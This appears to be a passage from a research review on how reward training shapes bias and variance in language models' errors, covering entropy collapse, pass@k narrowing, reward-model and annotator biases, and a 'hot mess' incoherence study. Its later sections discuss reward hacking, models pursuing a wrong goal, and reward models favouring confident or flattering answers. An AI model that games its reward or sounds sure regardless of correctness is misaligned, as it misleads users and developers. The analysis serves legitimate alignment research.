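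If a model collapsed when it was updated after each answer, an experimenter would need to check whether the cause was the frequency of the updates or a poor substitute for the baseline that a batch provides.

Some failures also appear late. Hu and colleagues tested a safeguard that ignores individual tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. The model's score on one benchmark reached 51.9%, then collapsed to 26.3% by update 1,237, while its training reward fell almost to zero. Applying the same threshold to whole answers kept training stable for more than 2,000 updates. Researchers who stopped at update 1,000 might well have judged both versions stable.

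### Scores that are randomly wrong

Automatic scorers make mistakes, and a learner that updates after every answer acts on each mistake separately. Suppose a program that checks answers gives the wrong verdict at random one time in five. A right answer then gets 1 point 80% of the time and a wrong answer gets 1 point 20% of the time, so the average gap between them falls from 1 to 0.6. If the model is right half the time, the scores vary as much as before. The useful part of the gradient shrinks to 60% of its size while the noise stays the same, so an update needs about 2.8 times as many answers to be as reliable as it would be with an error-free checker.

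This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, cites research on whether mistakes within a GRPO group are independent. If a checker rejects every correct answer written in an unfamiliar format, pooling eight such answers does not help, because all eight scores contain the same mistake. An experiment that varied both the error rate and the batch size could show how much random mistakes in particular harm per-example training. The step size would need retuning for each combination, because noisier scores require smaller steps.

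### Noisy training curves and finished models

Developers usually plot the average reward of each batch during training, and small batches make this curve look more erratic even if the model is the same. For a model that is right half the time, the curve jumps between 0 and 1 when each batch is a single answer, but typically stays within about 0.02 of 0.5 when each batch has 512 answers.

Scores on a fixed test are noisy too, because the model samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points on small benchmarks, one with only 30 problems. The models were not trained further between tests, so none of this variation came from differences between checkpoints.

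Hu and colleagues reduced sampling noise by drawing 32 answers to each of 60 problems. Scores still changed by about 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next, but sampling alone could explain that. If the variance of right-or-wrong answers to the same problem averages 0.1, which is plausible for a model with 30% accuracy, then two evaluations of an unchanged model would typically differ by 0.8 points. To measure checkpoint variance, a researcher has to estimate the sampling noise and subtract it.

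Even real fluctuation during training may not persist in the finished model. Developers often reduce the step size towards the end of training, which lets the parameters settle, and the version they release stays fixed. Its users see variance from sampling, while the earlier fluctuation affects them only by influencing which version they receive.

A smooth reward curve doesn't guarantee that a model's behavior is stable either. In another test by Hu and colleagues, changing how the training weighted long answers lowered the average reward only from 0.430 to 0.403 over about 150 updates, but the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 19% to 45%.

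### How much repeated runs differ

Few reward-training studies measure run-to-run variance with more than three runs, and the reported spread depends heavily on the task. *LODESTAR* (2026) used rewards to train a component that adjusts the prompts of an unchanged language model. Three runs with the training questions in different orders scored between 0.528 and 0.539, with a standard deviation of 0.0054. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the score by only 0.0010, so most of the spread came from the order and grouping of the questions.

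*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used rewards to adjust an image that accompanies the prompt. The runs differed only in the order of the prompts and the answers the model sampled during training. On four tasks, the standard deviation across three runs was between 1.7 and 3.1 percentage points. On a fifth, a tool-use task, scores ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%. The researchers tested the models with greedy decoding, so random sampling during testing cannot explain this range.

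Chance differences between runs can also affect something as narrow as answer formatting. In the experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, which used worked examples instead of rewards, the low-scoring run failed to write its answer on the requested line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Formatting failures may therefore explain much of the apparent gap in reasoning.

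Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread in scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be between about half and six times the estimate. None of these studies repeated its runs under different update schedules, so they do not show whether per-example feedback would widen the spread.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes closer to measuring both kinds of error because it tracks models' political leanings as well as the spread across seeds, but it compares training methods rather than the timing of feedback. One method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on later GRPO training varied between models.

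### Fresh answers, bias and sampling variance

Waiting to collect a batch also makes feedback older, and several experiments have varied this delay. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of using 102,400 answers in 800 updates. Accuracy was 28.45% when they collected 128 new answers for each update, and 26.80% when they collected 512 at a time and used them in four successive updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) likewise found that learning was slower at first when training used answers from older versions of the model. But *COPC* (2026) reports that a method that corrects for the age of the answers kept its advantage even when they were 64 updates old. Old feedback is therefore a separate problem with some batched schedules, and developers can reduce it.

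Lanchantin and colleagues trained models with DPO on mathematics and on following users' instructions, and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that writes the answers. For instruction following, a reward model scored the answers during training, and an automatic judge then compared the trained models' responses with those of a reference model. The model trained without refreshing won 53.2% of these comparisons. Models trained with refreshing every 10, 5 or 1 updates won 81.6%, 78.7% and 83.1%. Refreshing every 100 updates made training on this task too unstable, although it had worked well for mathematics.

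The models trained on fresher answers also wrote longer and longer responses, because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. Fresh feedback thus improved the models but also pushed them towards a systematic error in the reward model.

None of the experiments described here reports bias and variance together under different feedback timing. The mathematics results from Lanchantin and colleagues do allow a rough estimate, because they include the spread of each model's score over 50 sampled answers to each of 500 problems. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the target is always 1. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the split is

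(1 − p) = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left side is the average squared error, and the right side is squared bias plus sampling variance. If answers to different problems are independent, the average sampling variance equals 500 times the squared spread of the total score.

The model trained without refreshing had an accuracy of 53.7% and a spread of 1.6 percentage points, so its sampling variance was 500 × 0.016² = 0.13. Subtracting this from its error of 0.46 leaves a squared bias of about 0.33. The model trained with refreshing at every update had an accuracy of 58.7% and a spread of 1.2 points, which gives a sampling variance of 0.07 and a squared bias of 0.34. By this estimate, fresher feedback made the model more consistent and left its bias almost unchanged, the reverse of what Niu and Harvey found in people.

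The paper labels these spreads standard errors, but they are too large to be that for a 50-sample average, so the calculation treats them as the spread of single passes through the test. Each variance could also be off by a fifth or more, because it is estimated from 50 passes and a rounded figure. The experiment varied how fresh the answers were, but every update still pooled feedback on several problems. Each schedule had only one training run, so any difference due to the random seed would also appear in these figures as a difference in bias or sampling variance.

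## What reward training does to the variety and the slant of a model's answers

Fresher feedback made a model more consistent and left its bias almost unchanged, by the rough estimate from Lanchantin and colleagues' figures. Other research suggests that this may be common. After reward training, language models tend to give less varied answers, and they often pick up systematic errors from the scorer. If both effects are general, reward training reverses the trade-off that Niu and Harvey found in people. Most of the evidence compares models before and after ordinary batched training, so it shows the effect of rewards, and only a few results concern the timing of updates.

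### Entropy during training

A language model gives a probability p to every possible next token. *Entropy* measures how evenly it spreads that probability:

H = −(sum over all tokens of p × ln p)

H is 0 if the model always picks the same token, 0.33 if it splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens, and 0.69 if the split is even. The effective number of options is e^H, which is 1, 1.4 and 2 in these three cases.

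Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 models as they learned from checked answers to mathematics and programming problems. Unless the researchers intervened, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then declined towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy R followed a simple curve, with a and b fitted to each model and dataset:

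R = −a × e^H + b

For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, a model with two effective options scores 0.3, and the most it can score is 0.5, when only one option remains. Cui and colleagues conclude that training gains reward by reducing entropy and stalls when no entropy is left.

Entropy falls because rewards tend to go to tokens that are already likely. Favouring a likely token concentrates the probability further, while favouring a rare one spreads it out. Cui and colleagues found that a token's probability and its advantage stayed positively related through most of training, so the updates that concentrate probability dominated. This differs from the lock-in between two equally good answers, where one takes over purely by chance.

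Later results suggest that a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites studies with the opposite result, in which deliberately lowering entropy improved performance. Cui and colleagues' curve therefore seems to describe training without intervention, not a trade-off that applies to every model.

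Jin and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on how update frequency affects variety. They either used each batch of answers for a single update or split it into two or four parts and updated the model on each part in turn. More updates made entropy fall faster under the standard limits on how far a token's probability can move, and rise faster under a looser upper limit. The other settings stayed the same, so models with more updates could also move further per answer, which alone might explain both effects.

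### Variety of wording and inconsistency about the answer

Many token choices affect only the wording, so a fall in entropy doesn't show that a model gives the right answer more consistently. A model that can explain a solution in a hundred ways but always ends with 42 has high entropy and no variance in its answer. This variety is useful for a story or a list of ideas.

A model can also have very low entropy and still be inconsistent. Suppose it writes a 1,000-token solution in which every token has probability 1 except one, where it picks "add" or "subtract" with equal probability. Its average entropy is 0.69/1,000, or about 0.0007 nats per token, yet its final answer changes from one run to the next half the time.

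In Jin and colleagues' experiments, entropy closely tracked the diversity of the model's responses but was only weakly related to accuracy on individual prompts. During training, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy also depended on the benchmark. It was −0.89 on a programming test and +0.63 on a test of following instructions, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's final answers to find out whether it has become more consistent.

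### Success over repeated attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@64 of 73% and a pass@256 of 99% on that problem.

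Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a newer 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

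With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also sampled more randomly from the trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. This removed only part of the difference, so the trained model had lost more than randomness in choosing tokens.

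Yue and colleagues also looked at how often each model solved each problem. After training, there were more problems that the model solved nearly every time and more that it never solved, so it had become more consistent in both its successes and its failures.

Pass@k also gives the split between bias and variance. The squared bias on a right-or-wrong problem, (1 − p)², is also the chance that two attempts both fail. Averaged over problems, this means that

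squared bias = 1 − pass@2

sampling variance = pass@2 − pass@1

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO three times, using different seeds, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. The paper gives pass@1 and pass@4 but not pass@2. However, each further attempt must add less than the one before, and by amounts that fit the formula above, so pass@2 has to lie within a fairly narrow range. This gives the following estimates:

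| Benchmark | Squared bias before | Squared bias after | Sampling variance before | Sampling variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (harder) | 0.84–0.86 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.04–0.08 |
| MATH500 (easier) | 0.50–0.57 | 0.14–0.21 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.05–0.12 |

Squared bias fell substantially on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that accurate rewards reduce systematic error, and it counts against the idea that reward training merely makes a model repeat its mistakes more consistently. Sampling variance may have risen or fallen slightly. On average, then, these models show neither a trade of bias for inconsistency nor the reverse.

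Training hardly changed pass@256 on Omni-MATH as a whole (69.1% before and 68.3% after), but it lowered pass@256 by 39 points on a group of "boundary" problems. Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. The boundary problems were those it solved less than 10% of the time but had a better than 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts.

Zhou's explanation is that the right answer appears too rarely to earn a reward. GRPO compared eight answers to each problem. If the model is right 1% of the time, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and make the model's answers more uniform, so the rare right answer can disappear before training has reinforced it.

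If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its squared bias on that problem is 0.90 and its sampling variance is 0.05. If training makes the model always answer correctly, both fall to 0. If training makes it never answer correctly, variance still falls to 0 but squared bias rises to 1, so the model has traded inconsistency for bias.

Zhou's description of a model that commits entirely to one answer is an idealisation, and the experiments cover only one family of models, but an intervention supports the explanation. Zhou kept the trained model close to the base model on problems where all eight of the base model's attempts had failed, instead of applying the usual update. Pass@256 on boundary problems then rose by about 2 points instead of falling by 39. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% under ordinary GRPO, so higher accuracy did not require the drop in pass@256.

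In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, average pass@64 fell on mathematics and on other tasks as the number of updates per batch increased from one to four. Average accuracy on mathematics improved by less than one point. If this result held at equal movement per answer, frequent updates would narrow what a model can do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they scatter its answers. But Jin and colleagues did not adjust the step size, so we can't tell whether it would hold.

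Narrowing is common but not universal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reward training raised pass@256 in seven of the 15 model-benchmark pairs and lowered it in six, with an average change of −0.5 points. They then tried a different procedure. In each of three rounds, they found the problems a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and resumed reward training. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models.

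The base models had failed on 538 test problems, counting each model separately. The new procedure made 226 of these solvable, but it also made 38 previously solvable problems unsolvable. Cai and colleagues have not shown that rewards alone would have found the missing answers, because worked solutions contain information that a score does not. But their results do show that training can include rewards without narrowing a model's range.

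These tests could still miss a trade of bias for inconsistency between training runs. Zhou's three trained models had similar accuracy on Omni-MATH, between 24.3% and 26.0%. But models with the same accuracy can converge on different wrong answers, and pass@k counts all wrong answers the same way.

### Systematic errors in reward models

Programs that check mathematics usually score right answers higher than wrong ones, but a reward model trained on people's preferences may instead give higher scores to features that merely tend to accompany good answers.

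In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to affect the comparison. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

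Across the five features, people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while a strong reward model tended to score them higher. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Overall, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half, which is worse than chance.

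The reward models' training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of two responses used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. People may have chosen these responses for other reasons, such as better content, but a reward model can still learn to reward the list or jargon itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature lost, the reward models' disagreement with people fell only to 32.5%.

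However, a strong preference is not always an error. The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly preferred lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people least on this feature, at about 15%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used deliberately exaggerated responses and had people judge only 100 pairs per feature, so their figures may overstate how often reward models go wrong on ordinary text.

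Developers have tried to remove some of these biases, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking. It compared the scores they gave to wrong answers to school mathematics problems with the scores they gave to short and long versions of the right answer, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model did better when the right answer was long. The developers of several newer ones had tried to remove the preference for length but had reversed it, so these models did worse when the right answer was long, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above it.

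All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. This did not work well for flattery or for the bias towards the writing style of particular language models.

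Training on such scores would push a model to sound sure whether or not it was right. Jin and colleagues found a related problem even with mathematics problems whose answers were checked. After GRPO training, their model gave higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect responses, and the difference between the two shrank, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

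### Biases that annotators share

A reward model's errors matter only if the language model learns them. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, analysed which of the biases in people's votes can reach the trained model. In their account, annotator k prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ × (δ₁ − δ₂))

Here r is the true quality of a response, and δ is 1 if the response has some irrelevant attribute and 0 if it does not. The annotator's bias towards that attribute is θₖ, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability. Each annotator's bias can be written as a shared part plus an individual part:

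θₖ = θ̄ + εₖ

where θ̄ is the average over all annotators and the εₖ add up to zero.

The shared part depends only on the response, so a language model can learn it as a rule that applies to any text, "add θ̄ if the attribute is present". The individual part depends on who is voting, which is not in the model's input. No single model can favour long answers for one annotator and short ones for another when both give it the same prompt. The individual parts therefore act as noise, while the shared part acts like the constant error c in the one-number learner, which averaging cannot remove.

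More votes from the same population would not reveal the bias that annotators share either. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes look the same whether every annotator is biased towards an attribute by some amount or the attribute makes responses better by that amount. The votes determine only how the annotators' biases differ from one another, so someone has to decide on other grounds how much of the shared preference is legitimate.

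To test whether the bias reaches a trained model, Ferrara and colleagues ended each response in a dataset with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators with an average bias of about 1 towards woman-coded names. An annotator with a bias of exactly 1 would choose the response with the woman-coded name 73% of the time when two responses were equally good. Training with DPO raised a half-billion-parameter model's use of woman-coded names from 49.8% of signatures to 96.4%.

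The model's preference became much stronger than the annotators' because DPO multiplies the odds of the favoured attribute by e^(θ̄/β) if the model absorbs all of the annotators' shared bias, θ̄. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. If annotators lean moderately towards the attribute (θ̄ = 1) and β = 0.3, even odds become 28 to 1, so the model shows the attribute about 97% of the time.

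This is a clear case of the reverse exchange, in which the model becomes more consistent but more biased. If a woman-coded name counts as 1, a man-coded name counts as 0, and the target is an even split of 0.5, training reduced sampling variance from 0.25 to 0.035 and raised squared bias from almost 0 to 0.215. The total stayed at 0.25, as it must with this target. The lost variety was harmless, since nobody needs every letter to carry the same kind of name, but the slant that replaced it could matter a great deal.

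Methods designed for disagreement between annotators did little about a shared bias. One such method, which gives more weight to the groups for which the model performs worst, removed only 4 to 18% of the shift across the two attributes and two model sizes. Estimating the bias separately during training removed 81 to 95%, but developers must name the attribute in advance, and any bias they do not name stays in the model.

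The votes of 227 real annotators had less uniform effects. The annotators favoured longer responses and formatted ones about equally. After DPO, the small model's answers grew from an average of 289 tokens to 385, but the share with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which could be chance. A model can therefore learn a bias that annotators share, but the bias may not show up in its behaviour. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra length may have been useful.

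All these models learned from batches of stored votes, so the experiments don't test per-example feedback. But the analysis suggests that it matters whether the votes that arrive together come from one person or many. Suppose annotators' biases have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and a model receives 64 votes on equally good pairs. If the votes come from 64 different people, the share favouring the attribute will typically be within 6 percentage points of its long-run average. If they all come from one person, it will typically be off by about 16. Pooling many votes from one annotator averages out the randomness in each vote but leaves that annotator's individual bias in the update.

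### When feedback removes a bias and when it installs one

Feedback reduces a bias only if the scorer, on average, rates the right answer above the answers the model usually gives. The scorer can do this even if it makes many random mistakes. A reward model that penalises hedging may rate wrong answers above right ones on questions where the model hedges its right answers but not its wrong ones, even if it scores most other responses accurately. Training on those questions would then make the model worse.

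The model must also produce the right answer often enough for the scorer to reward it. The scores on Zhou's boundary problems were accurate, but right answers were so rare that the model often stopped producing them during training. Worked solutions can help because they show the model answers it would rarely or never produce itself.

The same feedback can remove some biases and add others in a single training run. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model made responses both better and longer. This risk is lower when training on math problems with checked answers, because the score depends only on the final answer. But a checker that rejects right answers in an unfamiliar format will still train the model to avoid that format.

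When feedback biases a model, it may also make the model more consistent, which makes the bias harder to notice. Ten letters from the model with the woman-coded signatures would probably include at most one man-coded name. A reader couldn't tell from those letters that the model had once used both kinds equally often.

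## Measuring bias and variance in the errors of released models

Researchers can measure a model's bias and variance by asking it the same question many times and comparing its answers with the right one. They need the right answer because a model's answers can be similar but all wrong in the same way. Hägele and colleagues used this method on released models to learn how more capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal, which would show up as variance.

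### Bias and variance on a multiple-choice question

The squared-error split suits numerical answers, so for multiple-choice questions Hägele and colleagues use a version that works on probabilities. Each response gives a probability to every option. If the right option gets probability p, the error is −ln p, which is 0 for a model that is certain and right and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The average error over many responses splits into two parts:

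average error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y puts probability 1 on the right option, f is the set of probabilities in one response, and f̄ is the central response. KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(a ‖ b) = sum over the options of a × ln(a/b)

The first part is the distance from the right answer to the central response, f̄, and corresponds to squared bias. The second is the average distance from f̄ to the individual responses and corresponds to variance. The two parts add up exactly to the total error only if f̄ is a geometric mean, which is calculated by taking the nth root of the product of the n probabilities each option received, then rescaling the results to sum to 1 across the options.

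A model is asked a question with two options, A and B, where A is right. Half the time it gives A a probability of 80%, and half the time 20%. The errors are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, which average 0.92. The geometric mean of the probabilities is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for A and the same for B, so the central response, rescaled to sum to 1, is 50% each. The bias term is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the remaining 0.22 is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 0.24.

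| Probability given to the right option | Error | Bias term | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% or 20%, equally often | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 95% or 20%, equally often | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The model in the second row expresses uncertainty and favours neither option, yet all of its error counts as bias. The model in the last row has a smaller error than the one above it but more than twice the error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

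For programming tasks, each automatic test counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the error is the squared difference from 1. If a model's code passes a test in 24 of 30 attempts, the mean error is 0.20, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers collected at least 30 responses to each question. They used GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software), and safety questions, for example about being disconnected. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family.

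For GPQA and MMLU, the model saw each question after ten different sets of example questions and answered three times per set. The measured variance therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as sampling variance. In a check with 100 o3-mini responses per question, the overall bias and variance stabilized after about 30 responses, though the values for individual questions did not necessarily stabilize by then.

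Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions it took. The evidence from the safety questions is weaker because the paper shows multiple-choice results only for the question sets with noticeable trends. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options, there was no defined right answer, so they measured only how much the content of the replies varied. The content generally varied more when the model reasoned for longer.

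Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

Longer reasoning probably does not itself cause the incoherence. With larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. One explanation that fits both results is that a model reasons for unusually long on attempts where it is uncertain, and those attempts end in a wider range of answers.

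The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest group, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias in every group. On the hardest questions their variance also fell, but more slowly than their bias, so error-incoherence could rise even though their answers were less scattered.

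### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that minimizes a quadratic function of four variables step by step. The function was about 50 times steeper in one direction than in another. The models learned from 20,000 runs of the procedure, each from a random starting point, to predict the next step, written out as digits. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 new starting points.

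Hägele and colleagues split the final distance from the bottom into bias and variance. Both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The variance in this experiment is the spread across starting points. It includes no sampling variance, because the models always picked the most probable digit, so a given starting point always led to the same end point. The models also learned from worked examples rather than rewards. The result therefore shows that bias and variance can fall at different speeds, but it gives little evidence about how reward feedback would affect either.

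### Averaging several answers

The researchers collected 320 responses from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities within groups of E responses. They compared ten non-overlapping groups of the same size, for values of E up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias did not change, as theory predicts for squared error on probabilities.

If a single response has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging 30 responses cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to 0.09, but leaves the squared bias at 0.10. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because the model usually can't undo an action and try again.

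### Missing the objective and having the wrong one

A model can be biased because it fails to do what its training rewarded, or because its training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues write this as

bias = bias relative to the training objective + error in the training objective

Suppose the right answer is 10, the reward is highest for 12, and the model's answers average 11.5. The average is 0.5 below the highest-reward answer, which is 2 above the right answer, so the total bias is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. More effective training would bring the model's average to 12 and increase the bias to 2.

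The researchers believe that their tasks had no meaningful error in the objective. They worry that where such an error exists, it will come to dominate, because greater capability reduces variance and the first kind of bias but not the second. They therefore want more research on badly specified goals and on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.

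### Disputes about "incoherence" and reasoning length

The word "incoherence" drew the most criticism. Critics pointed out that a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, while a broken model that gives every question the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. He replied that the nearly perfect model would be less worrying, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. He made an exception for models whose training directly rewarded a wrong goal.

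The team has since revised its blog post to state that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance, not how often a model fails or how well it keeps to a plan when it succeeds. One member suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name.

Critics also thought the paper overstated the effect of size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments. Two of the three main comparisons showed incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of these was the artificial optimiser, and the other was a survey in which a few people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence, and a few others ranked them by coherence. He concluded only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more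 coherent.

Another objection was that the small imitation optimisers were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein did not see a clear difference between the two, since a lack of ability can also produce a consistent tendency. This reply is reasonable as a description of errors, but bias that disappears as models become more able is weak evidence about whether an able model would pursue the wrong goal.

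One of two further criticisms of the link between reasoning length and incoherence was that it is trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If a test becomes harder and a model's pass rate drops from 80% to 20%, error-incoherence on that test falls from 0.8 to 0.2, because failure has become the model's usual result.

The other criticism, which is harder to dismiss, is that even for a single question, a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. Longer responses would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing responses to the same question controls for its overall difficulty but not for this effect of length.

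A post titled *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the incoherence measure combines errors that need different remedies. A model may lose track of important information during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or consider everything relevant and still choose badly. The post predicts that the first kind accounts for most of the measured incoherence and suggests testing this by repeating the important information just before the decision, but it reports no such test. Errors of the third kind would probably count mostly as bias, because a settled misjudgment should recur across attempts.

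*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a technical problem that arises when a model names one option instead of giving probabilities. The geometric mean then puts nearly all its weight on the model's most common answer, so the terms are approximately

bias term = L × (share of the most common answer − share of the right answer)

variance = L × (1 − share of the most common answer)

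where L is a constant of about 27.6, which comes from the tiny probability that the calculation uses in place of zero. If the most common answer is right, the bias term is zero and error-incoherence is about 1, whether the model is right 29 times out of 30 or only 16 times.

Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini gave probabilities in the main results, so this problem mainly affects the Qwen3 comparisons. Hägele and colleagues also report similar patterns with squared error on probabilities, which does not jump in this way. By that measure, a model that picks the right option 16 times out of 30 and the same wrong option the other 14 times has an error-incoherence of 0.53. The problem therefore casts more doubt on the exact levels than on the direction of the trends.

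### Measurements since summer 2025

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and AI models have become far more capable since then. No later study repeats their full analysis on current models, but several measure how consistent models' errors are.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3's answers with and without reasoning. The model's parameters are the same in both modes, so this isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. Althoubi collected eight answers per problem on five benchmarks, for two model sizes, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. This chance rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of GPQA questions. The models also made fewer errors when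 they reasoned, but the increase remained when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

This result may be compatible with the finding that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, because the two studies measured different things. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning and included switches between right and wrong answers in the variance. A model could well make more uniform errors with reasoning than without it, and still be least consistent on the attempts where it reasons longest.

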